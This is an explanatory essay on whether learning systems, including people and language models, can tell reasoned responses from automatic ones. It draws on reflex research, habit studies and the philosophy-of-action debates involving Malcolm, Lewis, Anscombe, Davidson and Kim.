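# Can a learning system tell whether its responses are reasoned or automatic?

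## What is the difference between a reasoned response and an automatic one?

A learning system is anything whose responses change lastingly with experience. People, animals and some machines are learning systems. The machines include language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text and usually also to answer questions. A learning system can reach a right answer by weighing the considerations for and against it, or the question can simply trigger the answer, as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. The two can look identical from the outside. Philosophers of action ask whether the system itself can know which happened, and psychologists and computer scientists have tried to test this. Everyday words such as "reflex", "habit" and "reason" are too loose for this question, so some definitions are needed first.

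### The basic terms

A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, the same whatever the system wants or believes. A standard example is the way the pupil narrows in bright light. Frith (2013) points out in *The psychology of volition* that nobody can bring this about by thought alone and nobody can stop it. Blinking is a less clear example, since a person can blink at will but cannot hold back the blink that follows a puff of air.

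Few responses fit this definition exactly. In *What do reflex and voluntary mean?*, Prochazka, Clarac and Loeb (2000) and two other neuroscientists tried to agree on what "reflex" means and ended up with five analyses. Agreement is difficult partly because even the simplest reflexes vary. The H-reflex, the electrical counterpart of the knee jerk, is largest when a person is at rest, smaller during walking and smaller still during running, and training can change its size in the long term. A reflex in the strict sense is therefore at one end of a scale, and real knee jerks are close to that end but don't quite reach it.

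An automatic response is any response, inborn or learned, that something triggers without the system weighing reasons for it. John Rothwell, one of the five neuroscientists, gives the example of a driver so engrossed in a problem on the way home from work that he cannot afterwards recall the route. The drive was not a reflex, since he must have stopped at red lights and taken the right turnings. Psychologists often define the word more narrowly. Moors (2016), in a review of research on automaticity, lists lack of control, lack of consciousness, efficiency and speed among the features that theorists have used to explain it. None of these is part of the definition used here, so an automatic response can be slow.

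A habit is a learned automatic response that persists when the system no longer wants its outcome. Suppose the driver moved house last month but pulls up outside his old address. Habit took him there, because the familiar junctions triggered the familiar turns even though he did not want to go to that house. Cognitive neuroscientists similarly define habits as automatic behaviours triggered by stimuli and not driven by a representation of a current goal, as Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) note in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*. A goal-directed action, by contrast, typically changes when the value of its outcome changes. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *The evaluation of devaluation*, and tests for habit exploit it. The line between the two is not sharp, and *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis of habit research on alcoholism,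 places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

Learning is a lasting change in how a system responds, caused by its experience. A child who avoids a stove after burning her hand on it has learned something. *What is learning?* (2013) objects to definitions that rest on "experience" and instead defines learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. The psychologist Jan De Houwer has since widened "organism" to "system". He explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so defining learning by storage makes them hard to compare. None of these definitions requires the child to have thought about stoves.

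A reasoned response is one that a system gives because of considerations that support it, and that would change if those considerations changed. Someone takes an umbrella because rain is forecast, and would have left it at home if the forecast had been dry. This working definition needs both conditions. An eye's pupil meets the second, since it would respond differently in dimmer light. Bright light may even be a good reason for the pupil to narrow, but it does not narrow for that reason. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) describes a related distinction in the philosophy of action, where philosophers separate actions from twitches and autonomic responses by asking whether states such as intentions, beliefs and desires explain the behaviour.

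### The attempt to build behaviour out of reflexes

In the first three decades of the twentieth century, many physiologists and psychologists hoped that the reflex would account for all other kinds of response. Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, traces this programme through three leading figures. One of them, Jacques Loeb, worked mainly on invertebrates. He described a reflex as a process in which a change in the sensory nerve endings travels to the central nervous system and then to the motor nerves, where it makes a muscle contract. He thought reflexes were the elementary components of the nervous system, and that science should derive everything more complicated from them.

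Ivan Pavlov added an account of learning. Dogs salivate at food from birth, which he called an unconditioned reflex. If a metronome regularly ticks when the food arrives, the dog comes to salivate at the ticking, which is a conditioned reflex. Pavlov held that the two kinds together determine all action, and he posited no higher mental structure controlling them. His followers Clark Hull and H. D. Baernstein suggested in 1929 that the conditioned reflex might be the basic mechanism of "the entire mental life", and proposed to test the idea by building a machine with such reflexes.

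Charles Sherrington treated the reflex as the unit of nervous integration and thought that running, walking and leaping were sequences of reflexes, but he never endorsed the claim about mental life. He also conceded that the simple reflex was probably an abstraction, a "convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because all parts of the nervous system are connected and none reacts in isolation.

The supposedly elementary reflexes turned out to be unstable. Sherrington himself found that the patch of skin from which he could elicit a dog's scratch reflex shifted from day to day, and that the response changed with it. Pavlov had to keep his dogs in a special isolation chamber to get regular results, and after many rounds of conditioning, two of them fell into a stupor and stopped giving the expected response to either kind of stimulus. When a reflex failed to appear, defenders of the theory posited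 an inhibiting process, often without independent evidence. They labeled a confined dog's restless movement the "freedom reflex". The neurologist Kurt Goldstein concluded that these reflexes were products of the laboratory, and often of the surgery that preceded the experiment.

Some movement also occurred without a stimulus. Prochazka and colleagues describe a 1911 experiment in which Thomas Graham Brown disconnected a cat's spinal cord from both the brain and the sensory nerves. The hind-leg muscles still contracted in the alternating rhythm of walking, which is hard to explain if walking is a chain of reflexes, each setting off the next.

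In *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain*, Chirimuuta (2024) declines to say that such findings ended the reflex theory, on the ground that nobody has yet done the historical research that would show how much the criticisms mattered. Computation clearly replaced the reflex as the favourite simplifying idea in the middle of the century, and Chirimuuta counts the invention of the digital computer as one factor among several. The new idea was just as mechanistic as the old one, since scientists gave up the claim that fixed units make up all behaviour without giving up the claim that behaviour has physical causes.

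### Caused, flexible, examined

People who argue about reflexes and reasons often mix up at least three distinctions: whether a response has a cause, whether it is fixed or flexible, and whether the system examines it.

If the mechanist thesis is true, every movement of an organism can be fully explained in physical terms, without reference to purposes. Every response then has a cause, including the reasoned ones. This is consistent with the working definition of a reasoned response, which does not require that the response be uncaused. Frith argues that when an animal or a person makes a choice for the sake of an expected outcome, the choice is rational but "still determined". Unpredictability is not a mark of reasoning either. A cockroach that senses a movement of air runs away from that side at an angle no observer can predict, which makes it hard to catch, but hardly anyone would say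 it has reasons for the angle.

Whether a response is flexible is a separate question from whether it is reasoned. Some fish have a very fixed escape response. They bend into a C-shape and dart away from any sudden change of pressure on one side of the body. The tentacled snake exploits this by nudging the water on the far side of the fish, so that the fish jumps into its mouth. But a stick insect's leg reflex resists an imposed movement when the animal is inactive and assists it when the animal is active. The same stimulus gets opposite responses, with no sign that the insect is weighing reasons. Prochazka and colleagues observe that engineers find nothing odd in this, because a controller with many inputs and a set of conditional rules will respond differently in different states and can still be wholly deterministic. A reasoned response also looks fixed as long as the reasons stay the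 same, as when a careful person gives the same answer to the same sum every time.

A system examines a response when it inspects and assesses the response or the grounds for it. Patients with alien limb syndrome, a rare condition that can follow a stroke in the frontal areas of the brain, constantly examine movements they did not will. The affected arm reaches out and grasps nearby objects. The patient watches the movement, finds it irritating and may sit on the hand to stop it, but this examination does not make the grasping a reasoned response. A driver, by contrast, might brake because a ball has rolled into the road and children run after balls, when she would not have braked for a plastic bag. She plausibly had a reason for braking even if she never thinks about it again.

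A single act can also be partly reasoned and partly automatic. *On Automaticity and Control* proposes that a process is automatic or controlled only with respect to particular features. For example, a person chooses to reach for a cup, but muscles in the back tense beforehand to keep the body steady, and the person neither notices this nor can prevent it without giving up the reach. Asking whether a response was automatic therefore requires specifying which part of it is meant.

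### Is 91 prime?

The question "Is 91 prime?" makes the problem easier to see. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only whole-number factors are 1 and itself, and 91 looks prime. It is odd, so 2 does not divide it. Its digits add up to 10, so 3 does not either, and 5 does not because 91 does not end in 0 or 5. Only primes up to the square root of 91, about 9.5, need checking, because any factor above that is paired with one below it. The only one left is 7, and 7 × 13 = 91, so the answer is "no".

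Suppose two systems are asked whether 91 is prime, and both answer "no". In the first, the question triggers a stored answer. The second divides and finds that 91 is 7 × 13. If asked how they got there, both may say "I divided", but this is true only of the second.

Both answers have causes, and neither system needs to have examined anything. The divider's answer is reasoned because the factorisation supports "no" and the answer depends on it. If every division had left a remainder, as it would for 97, the divider would have answered "yes". A recaller that has stored nothing about 97 has no answer to give. Testing other numbers could therefore identify a recaller, but one with a long enough table of primes would pass for a long time.

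The same person can also work out an answer by division at one age and recall it at another. Actions can change in a similar way. According to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, newly learned behaviours are goal-directed at first and are likely to become mostly habitual after extensive training in similar conditions. The paper is not about arithmetic, but anyone who once had to work out 6 × 7 and now just knows it will recognise the pattern. If such a person says "I divided", she may be describing how she found the answer at school years ago, not how she produced it just now.

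### What being able to tell requires

When the divider reports "I divided", it is right, but accuracy alone doesn't mean it can tell whether it divided. The process it describes must also have caused the report, and the report must do more than repeat what an observer could infer.

The recaller's answer "I divided" is inaccurate, and would be even if the recaller believed it. The accurate answer would have been "I remembered that one". Frith describes patients who, after damage to the right side of the brain, are unaware that their left arm is paralysed and sincerely claim that they can and do move it. A sincere but invented explanation of one's own response is called a confabulation, and the recaller's answer may well be one.

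A self-report can be accurate by luck, though. Suppose the divider says "I divided" after every arithmetical answer because people generally say that when asked how they did a sum. The report is right this time, but the divider would have said the same after a lookup. A self-report counts as grounded only if the internal state or process it describes caused it.

The least obvious requirement concerns observers. Introspection, in the sense that matters here, is access to one's own internal states that does not rest on evidence an outside observer also has. Suppose the divider notices that its answer took four seconds, knows that remembered answers take less than one, and concludes that it must have divided. The conclusion is accurate, and the division did cause it, by way of the delay, but a bystander with a stopwatch could have reached it too. Introspection can still involve inference. Frith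 argues that even the ordinary feeling of being the author of one's actions is indirect and depends on unconscious inferences from prior expectations and sensations of movement. Some of that evidence is available only to the person who moves.

In the example, we know which processes ran because they are stipulated. In a real case, we have to find out which process ran before we can say whether the report was accurate. Rothwell raised this difficulty at the end of his discussion of voluntary movement. He asked whether an observer can tell from outside that a movement was voluntary or must rely on the report of the person who moved, and how anyone could verify the report in that case. He wondered whether some pattern of brain activity might serve as a sign, but went no further.

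The three requirements concern the truth of a report, its causes and the evidence behind it. A system might meet them whether or not it is conscious, that is, whether or not there is anything it feels like to be that system. A fully conscious person, meanwhile, may have no idea how she reached an answer. Clinicians do, however, take non-reflexive behaviour as a sign of consciousness when they assess patients with severe brain injuries, as *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* explains. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* cautions that automatic behaviours can be complex, and that they neither depend on consciousness nor provide evidence of it. A clinician can accept both points, but still has to decide which of a patient's movements are automatic, and cannot do so from their complexity alone.

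## Can a response be both physically caused and reasoned?

The working definition of a reasoned response allows it to have a physical cause. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, at least when the physical cause fully explains the movement. When a tap below the knee makes a patient's leg swing, nobody asks what the patient was trying to achieve, because the tap and the nerves explain the swing. If science could explain every movement that way, it might never be worth asking what someone was trying to achieve, and there would be no reasoned responses to distinguish from automatic ones.

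### Malcolm's argument

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm developed this thought into an argument in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagines a finished science of the nervous system that explains and predicts every bodily movement except those that outside forces produce. Each of its laws has the form "whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement." The laws refer to nerve impulses and muscle contractions but never to desires, beliefs or purposes. No such science existed in 1968 and none exists now, so Malcolm considers what would be true of people if the mechanist thesis were true.

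Everyday explanations instead cite what a person wants and believes. If a man climbs a ladder to get his hat off a roof, we explain that he wanted the hat and believed he had to climb to get it. This explanation relies on the principle that someone who wants a thing, and believes that a certain act is necessary for getting it, will do the act unless something prevents it. Malcolm holds that this principle is true because of what the words mean. If the man had a ladder, was not afraid of heights, and had nothing else holding him back, but still stayed on the ground, then he did not really want his hat. Laws about neurons are different, because nobody could work out from the meanings of words that a particular neural state raises the right arm.

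Malcolm also denies that neural laws could underlie the everyday principle as a law about cells might underlie a law about hunger. Going without food makes people hungry only because it starves their cells, so fasting would not cause hunger if something else kept the cells supplied. Malcolm thinks the link between wanting and doing cannot fail, so it cannot depend on any law of nature. Brain research could therefore never show that the everyday principle is false, only that it never applies to anybody, which Malcolm thinks a complete neural theory would show.

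Suppose a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, and his neural state is sufficient for every movement of his limbs. Malcolm argues that the man would then have climbed in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted the hat. But calling one thing the cause of another normally implies that the second would not have happened without the first, so the want did not cause the climb. If a theory explains all movements by neural states in this way, Malcolm concludes, it implies that no want or intention ever causes a movement.

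An opponent will reply that without the want, there would have been no such neural state and so no climb. Malcolm rejects three theories that would support this reply. Identity theorists hold that the intention is the neural state. Malcolm objects that confirming this would require finding out whether the intention is located in the man's brain, which he thinks makes no sense. Epiphenomenalists hold that the neural state causes both the intention and the climb, while the intention causes nothing. Malcolm objects that the world might then have been such that everyone always did what they intended not to do, which he considers absurd. Logical behaviourists define an intention as a pattern of behaviour. But a man can intend to climb a ladder and then stop because he thinks he will look ridiculous, and nobody could list all such exceptions without mentioning further wants and beliefs.

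The objection to identity theory is the weakest of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* points out that advances in brain science might make it plausible to assign mental states precise locations and durations, even if nobody ordinarily does. Malcolm would have complained that this changes the ordinary concepts, but sciences often do that.

### The door, the knob and the hand

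Malcolm also gives an example. A man turns a doorknob, the door opens, and we say that he opened it. Then we learn that an electric mechanism concealed in the door opened it at that moment, and that turning the knob had no effect on the mechanism. So he did not open the door. He can still say that he turned the knob, until we learn that another mechanism turned it independently of his hand. He can then still say that he moved his hand, but the neural theory completely explains that motion too.

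Malcolm sees that the hand is a special case. With the door and the knob, the man did something that would normally have produced the result but this time did not. But a person usually does nothing further to make his hand move. Nerve impulses travel down the arm, but they are not things he does. Malcolm concludes that if the mechanist thesis is true, we should not say the man moved his hand, though it would also be misleading to say he did not, since that suggests the hand stayed still.

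The example has another weakness. Malcolm has to stipulate that the motor in the door works independently of the knob. Otherwise the man could have opened the door by means of the motor, as people open garages with a remote control. Malcolm doesn't stipulate that the man's neurons work independently of his intention, only that the neural theory explains the movement without mentioning the intention. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, a reply to Malcolm, objects that a theory may not mention an intention even though the events it describes would not have occurred without that intention.

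Malcolm concludes that if the mechanist thesis is true, nobody has intentions, desires or beliefs. He thinks intentions are so closely tied to behaviour that a creature's "intentions" would not be intentions if they never affected what it did. Some intentions might seem to be an exception because they are not causes. A driver who suddenly brakes on purpose has no time to form an intention beforehand, and Malcolm counts her intention as part of what makes the braking an action, not as a cause of it. But most such actions belong to larger activities whose parts do have purposes. A man painting a wall dips his brush in order to paint, and if nobody ever does one thing in order to do another, nobody paints walls. Malcolm adds that if nobody has intentions, desires or beliefs, nobody can assert the mechanist thesis without contradiction. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe has argued separately that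 people's ability to learn rules out predicting their actions from constant causes.

In a postscript, Malcolm takes back part of his argument. The crucial premise is that the same movements cannot have both a complete neural explanation and a complete purposive one. "I do not believe I have really proved this to be impossible," he writes. He still feels that a string of sounds stops seeming like speech once he thinks of neurons producing it, especially if he imagines a technician at the controls. He wonders whether a misleading analogy causes this feeling, and hopes somebody will defend the other view convincingly.

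Malcolm's analogy may well be misleading. He asks us to picture a small boy running after a ball while a neurologist predicts or controls every movement of his limbs, paying no attention to where the ball is. If the boy's movements had nothing to do with the ball's position, he would have run the same way had it rolled into the hedge, and he was not chasing it. But light from the ball reaches an ordinary boy's eyes and changes the state of his brain, and Malcolm's theory was supposed to cover the effects of such stimulation. The complete physical explanation of an ordinary chase would therefore include the ball, while the explanation of a remote-controlled run would include the neurologist instead.

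### Lewis, Anscombe and the word "because"

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, had made a similar argument about beliefs twenty years earlier. The third chapter of his *Miracles* (1947) argues against naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature, a single interlocking system. In his example, one man thinks a dog is dangerous because he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. Another thinks so because the dog is black and a black dog bit him when he was a child. The second explanation discredits the belief. Lewis thought this was because irrational causes are enough to explain it, and he concluded that no thought is valid if it can be fully explained that way. He argued that naturalism explains all thoughts by such causes and therefore discredits every belief, including the belief in naturalism.

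The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. According to *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she also thought naturalism in this sense was untenable, but she considered his argument against it faulty. She argued that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Being bitten as a child is an irrational cause of a belief about dogs, since fears of that kind are known to produce unreasonable beliefs. The firing of a neuron is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, so finding neurons behind a belief is no reason to doubt it. She also asked what Lewis could mean by wondering whether reasoning is valid, when people learn the word "valid" by learning to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

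According to *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), her main criticism was that explaining a belief by its grounds and explaining it by its causes are different kinds of explanation and do not compete. Suppose a woman has just worked out that 91 is not prime, and someone asks why she thinks so. She could answer that 7 × 13 = 91. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments could explain her belief by describing events in her brain, but that explanation would not correct her answer.

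Lewis accepted part of this. For a new edition in 1960, he replaced the last ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones and changed "irrational" to "non-rational". The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, makes Anscombe's distinction between causes and grounds. If we say Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday, we give a cause. If we say he must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet, we give a ground, since his lying in bed is evidence that he is ill but did not make him ill.

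Lewis then uses the distinction to ask what the grounds for a belief have to do with anyone's coming to believe it. If a belief is an event, and causes fully account for it, it would apparently have occurred whether or not there were any grounds for it. Malcolm later raised a very similar worry about movements. Lewis answers that one thought can cause another when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. The thinker has to see this, because if being a ground were enough, anyone who thought "This is glass" would draw every conclusion that follows from it. But he doubts that naturalism allows for this kind of seeing. What someone knows must determine the act of knowing, he says, and if other causes fully explained the act, it would not be knowledge, just as a ringing in the ears is not hearing if a bad cold fully explains it.

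The comparison with hearing counts against his argument. When someone hears a church bell, sound waves reach the ear and set off impulses in a nerve, and the physical explanation may have no gaps. The ringing that comes with a cold isn't hearing, because no bell is among its causes. It would be odd to say this is because its causes are physical, since real hearing has physical causes too. Arithmetic is a harder case, because a bell gives off sound waves and the fact that 7 × 13 = 91 gives off nothing. Any effects must come from the woman's own working, in the marks on her paper or the states of her brain that stand for the numbers.

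Lewis also argues that natural selection could not have produced reason. He says selection improves responses to the environment, but people know about light through experiments and inferences, and even the sharpest eyesight would not have given them that knowledge. This is a good argument for distinguishing useful responses from reasoned ones, but it does not show that reasoning cannot be a physical process, which is the stronger claim Lewis needs.

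Anscombe thought the revision much better than the original, but according to Smilde, she wrote in 1981 that there was still no answer to how grounds are connected with the actual occurrence of a belief. Her own distinction shows that two answers to "why?" can both be correct, but not whether the woman's grounds influenced what she came to believe. Leadership University's *Lewis on Naturalism* reconstructs Lewis's argument on the premise that people cannot generally be reasoning well if having or lacking good grounds makes no causal difference to what they conclude. A defender of physical causation can accept that premise and reply that grounds do make a causal difference.

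### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson gave essentially this reply for actions in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose someone has two reasons to take an umbrella to a friend's house. She knows that rain is likely, and she would like the friend, who gave her the umbrella, to see her using it. She takes it only to please him. Both reasons support taking it equally well, so their support for the act can't settle which one she acted on. Davidson's answer is that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act.

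People who denied that reasons could be causes often said that wanting and doing are connected in meaning, whereas causes and effects are not. Davidson pointed out that causes and effects are events, and that we can describe the same event in many ways. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its meaning alone, but something still caused the fire. The laws that link two events may also describe them in terms that everyday explanations don't use. Wanting to climb and then climbing could fall under a law about neurons and muscles even if no law mentions wanting.

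In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson added that each particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict law connects kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. For example, when two people each want their hat, their desires may be different kinds of neural event. This greatly weakens Malcolm's complaint that nobody could explain how having an intention and being in a neural state might be the same property, because Davidson does not claim that they are.

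Alvin Goldman answered Malcolm in *The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose* (1969). Suppose laws of nature link a person's wants and beliefs at a given moment with the state of the nervous system at that moment, so that neither occurs without the other. Then the want and the neural state can each be sufficient for the climb, even if they are not identical. The man would not have climbed without the want, because he would not have been in that neural state. Malcolm's inference looks doubtful in other cases as well. A physicist can explain why the liquid in a thermometer rises by describing how molecules collide, without using the word "hot", but it does not follow that the liquid would have risen in cold water.

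The reply in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* assumes even less, suggesting only that the man's wanting his hat corresponded to some complex configuration of his body on this occasion. It also denies that an intention, as such, could push a muscle. Intentions explain actions and neurons explain movements, so they could compete only if the intention might have produced the movement instead of the neurons. A man's left hand can compete in this way with the nerves of his right arm, because it can push the right hand along, but his intention cannot. This avoids the conflict but makes Davidson's question hard to answer. If the wish to please a friend had no effect on anything in the woman's body, it is unclear what made that wish, rather than the forecast, her reason for taking the umbrella.

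Daniel Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) gives another defence of the view that one movement can have two explanations, using the example of a chess-playing computer. An engineer could in principle predict the computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits. Its opponent could predict the same move by asking what a sensible player would do in that position. Dennett called these methods the physical stance and the intentional stance. He saw no reason why success with one should show that the other is mistaken, and he was surely right. But the opponent's method would work equally well on a machine that looked up every move in an enormous table, so predicting the right move doesn't show which process produced it.

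### Are there too many causes?

Jaegwon Kim took up the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989). He argued that an event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. In later work he developed this into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Applied to the man on the ladder, it shows that four plausible claims cannot all be true:

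1. The man's wanting his hat caused his legs to move.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so a neural state also caused his legs to move.
3. The want and the neural state are different things.
4. The movement did not have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment.

Anyone who keeps the last three claims has to give up the claim that the want caused anything. This argument is better than Malcolm's because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that the man would have climbed anyway. It is also a problem for Goldman, because a lawful link between the want and the neural state might not make the want a cause. A falling barometer reliably accompanies an approaching storm because low air pressure causes both, but the barometer does not cause the storm.

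Davidson can reject the third claim because he thinks the want is a neural event. His critics then ask whether the event moves the man's legs because it is a want for a hat, or only because of its electrical and chemical properties. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. The glass would have shattered even if her words had meant something else, or nothing. If wants are like that, what the want is about makes no difference to whether the man's legs move, and no response could count as reasoned.

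Kim himself did not conclude that beliefs and intentions do nothing. He thought that to have a belief is to be in some inner state that plays a certain causal role, so that whatever neural state plays the role in a particular person is that person's belief. He too could then reject the third claim. (He thought that this would fail for the way experiences feel, but a response can be reasoned whether or not it feels like anything.)

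Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) questions whether a sufficient cause always excludes others. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but its being red was still relevant. Its being red made the difference, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. By the same reasoning, the man's wanting his hat may have made the difference to his climbing, even though some precise neural state was sufficient, if he would also have climbed with the same want and slightly different neurons firing. Kim's defenders can still object that red has no causal effect beyond that of scarlet. But we usually want to know which changes would have altered the outcome, and Yablo's account tells us that.

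Even if the exclusion argument succeeded completely, the practical problem of telling reasoned responses from automatic ones would remain. Dividing 91 by 7 and remembering that 91 is not prime are different physical processes. A philosopher convinced that wants and beliefs cause nothing would still have to distinguish the two processes, perhaps under other names.

### Reasons that work in the wrong way

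If Davidson is right, a reasoned response must have the reason among its causes. He recognised that this is not enough. In *Freedom to Act* (1973) he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They would also justify letting go, at least from his point of view, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain.

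The causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man wants to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The thought agitates him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. Unlike the climber, who is not really doing anything, the driver is performing an action, though not the one he had planned.

Goldman said that wants and beliefs must cause an action "in a certain characteristic way", and left it largely to science to find out what that way is. Davidson despaired of spelling it out. Christopher Peacocke's *Holistic Explanation* (1979) is more informative. It proposes, roughly, that the details of a movement must depend on the details of the intention. When someone loosens his grip intentionally, how far he loosens it depends on how far he means to. The climber's nervousness would have opened his hand by the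 same amount whether he meant to loosen his grip slightly or let go. Peacocke also noticed a problem case, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions and stimulates the nerves to match them exactly. The movements would then depend on the intentions in every detail, but it is far from clear that the patient would be making them. The case resembles Malcolm's example of the technician, but here it is a problem for compatibilists. No account has yet dealt with all these cases to everyone's satisfaction.

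Answers to questions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a woman is asked whether 91 is prime. She divides it by 7, finds no remainder, and is so annoyed at having nearly mistaken it for a prime that she snaps "No!", as she would at any annoyance. The factors she found support her answer, and they caused it. If the number had been 97, she would have found none and would not have snapped. So her answer seems to satisfy the working definition of a reasoned response, even though it was an outburst. The "because" in that definition has to mean more than "as an effect of".

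A different question would show that her answer was an outburst. If someone asks her whether 91 is composite, meaning that it has whole-number factors besides 1 and itself, she will find the same factors, become just as cross and snap "No!" again, even though the right answer is now "yes". A person who answers for the reason changes her answer when the same facts support a different one.

### What each side would have to show

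To complete Malcolm's argument, someone would have to show that the man's neural state could have occurred without his intention, as the motor in the door could have run without anyone touching the knob. The fact that neuroscientists can describe the state without mentioning the intention is not enough. A defender of Lewis would have to show that no physical process could make a person's conclusions depend on whether the grounds for them are good. Pocket calculators make that harder to believe, since what they display depends on the sum. The defender can reply that the calculator's designers did the reasoning, but then has to explain why evolution and schooling could not build a similar dependence into a brain.

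Compatibilists also have two problems to solve. They need to answer the soprano example by showing how the effects of a neural state can depend on what it stands for, and to describe the right kind of causal chain without simply calling it the kind that occurs when people act for reasons. So far, their task seems smaller because they have partial answers to both problems, whereas Malcolm admitted that he had not proved his crucial premise.

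Watching the man on the ladder can't settle the dispute, because Malcolm and Goldman expect the same neurons to fire and the same legs to move. But if the compatibilists are right, reasoned and automatic responses have different causal processes, and observation can help distinguish them. Suppose the man is on the third rung when he sees the hat blow down again. If he was climbing to fetch it and has no other errand on the roof, he will come down. An experimenter could also look inside a system for steps that its answer depends on. If a system reaches "no" by dividing, disabling its ability to divide should stop it from reaching the answer that way, while a system that merely remembers the answer should give it as quickly as before.

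## Does anyone who argues thereby show that they act?

Some philosophers think they can settle the dispute over reasons and physical causes without observing anybody. Someone who argues that people never act for reasons seems to be acting for reasons herself, which would make her a counterexample to her own claim. Epicurus argued this way around 300 BC against people who believed that everything happens by necessity, and Malcolm did so in 1968 against the mechanist thesis. If this argument works, anything that argues has shown that it acts. Chatbots can produce arguments on any topic, so we would then need to know whether that counts as arguing.

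### "I am unconscious"

A performative contradiction is a statement whose content conflicts with what asserting it presupposes. An example is a man saying "I am unconscious". He cannot say this truthfully, because he has to be conscious to tell anyone anything, although a doctor could truthfully say the same of him during an operation. An ordinary contradiction, such as "I am tall and I am not tall", is false whoever says it and even if nobody does.

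In 1962 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used the idea of "performative inconsistency" to interpret Descartes. Descartes would have defeated his own attempt to assert "I do not exist", even though the sentence is not contradictory, since he might never have been born. Around the same time, J. L. Austin was studying speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning and stating. He noticed that "John's children are all bald" misfires if John has no children, because the speaker takes for granted that he has some.

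The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel combined these ideas into a general charge, which Jürgen Habermas adopted. According to *Contradictions and Paradoxes*, a study of Habermas and Derrida, the charge applies only when a statement conflicts with something the speaker could not avoid presupposing. It would not apply to a man who shouts "I am whispering", since he could have whispered it. Habermas used the charge first against Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, and later against Nietzsche and his successors. He thought they relied on reason to condemn reason as a whole.

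Beliefs can defeat themselves too. Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*, illustrates two ways this can happen with an imaginary student called Tommy. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, the belief is false because he holds it. If he instead believes that none of the beliefs he acquires today will be justified, he may be right, but then he isn't justified in believing it. This second belief is therefore either false or unjustified, and we can't tell which from the example.

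### Epicurus on necessity

Two short passages by Epicurus survive on this subject. In one, he says that a man who believes everything happens by necessity cannot criticise a man who denies it, since he has to admit that the denial happens by necessity too. In the other, he complains that the defender of necessity argues as if his opponent were responsible for talking nonsense. The Greek for "responsible" means "because of himself", as opposed to because of something outside him.

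The remark about criticism is fairly easy to answer. A believer in necessity can correct an opponent, as he would correct a child's sum, because he expects the correction to be one of the causes that change the other person's mind. He may have to stop blaming people for their errors, but he can still point out the errors.

In *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (2019), Chevarie-Cossette looks for a stronger argument in the two passages. Persuading someone by argument means appealing to their reason. If reason requires free will, then anyone who argues against free will, even with themselves, relies on what they deny. But it's doubtful that reason requires free will. Someone who follows a conclusive proof cannot help believing the result, and nobody calls her irrational. A heroin addict in treatment acts rationally when he takes the safe dose a doctor gives him, whether or not he can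 refuse it.

Chevarie-Cossette concludes that the charge of self-defeat fails, but thinks opponents of free will can learn from it. If they say that people ought to stop believing in free will, and if "ought" implies "can", then they are assuming that people have real alternatives. They must either accept this or deny that "ought" implies "can".

Acting for reasons is also closely connected to believing for reasons, and Malcolm's argument depends on this connection. For example, the fact that wealth is unequally distributed may be a reason to give to charity, and also a reason to believe that one should. Anyone who says that the physical causes of a gift stop this fact from being the giver's reason will have to say the same about the physical causes of the belief. A theory that ruled out reasons for acting would therefore probably also rule out reasons for believing, including reasons for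 believing the theory.

### Malcolm's two paradoxes

Malcolm's first paradox starts from his earlier conclusion that if the mechanist thesis is true, nobody has intentions. To assert something, a person has to utter a sentence intentionally. So if the thesis is true, nobody asserts anything, and anyone who did assert the thesis would thereby prove it false. Malcolm finds a contradiction in claiming both that the thesis is true and that someone asserts it, but not in the thesis alone. He accepts that the earth might have contained only creatures whose every movement a neural theory could explain.

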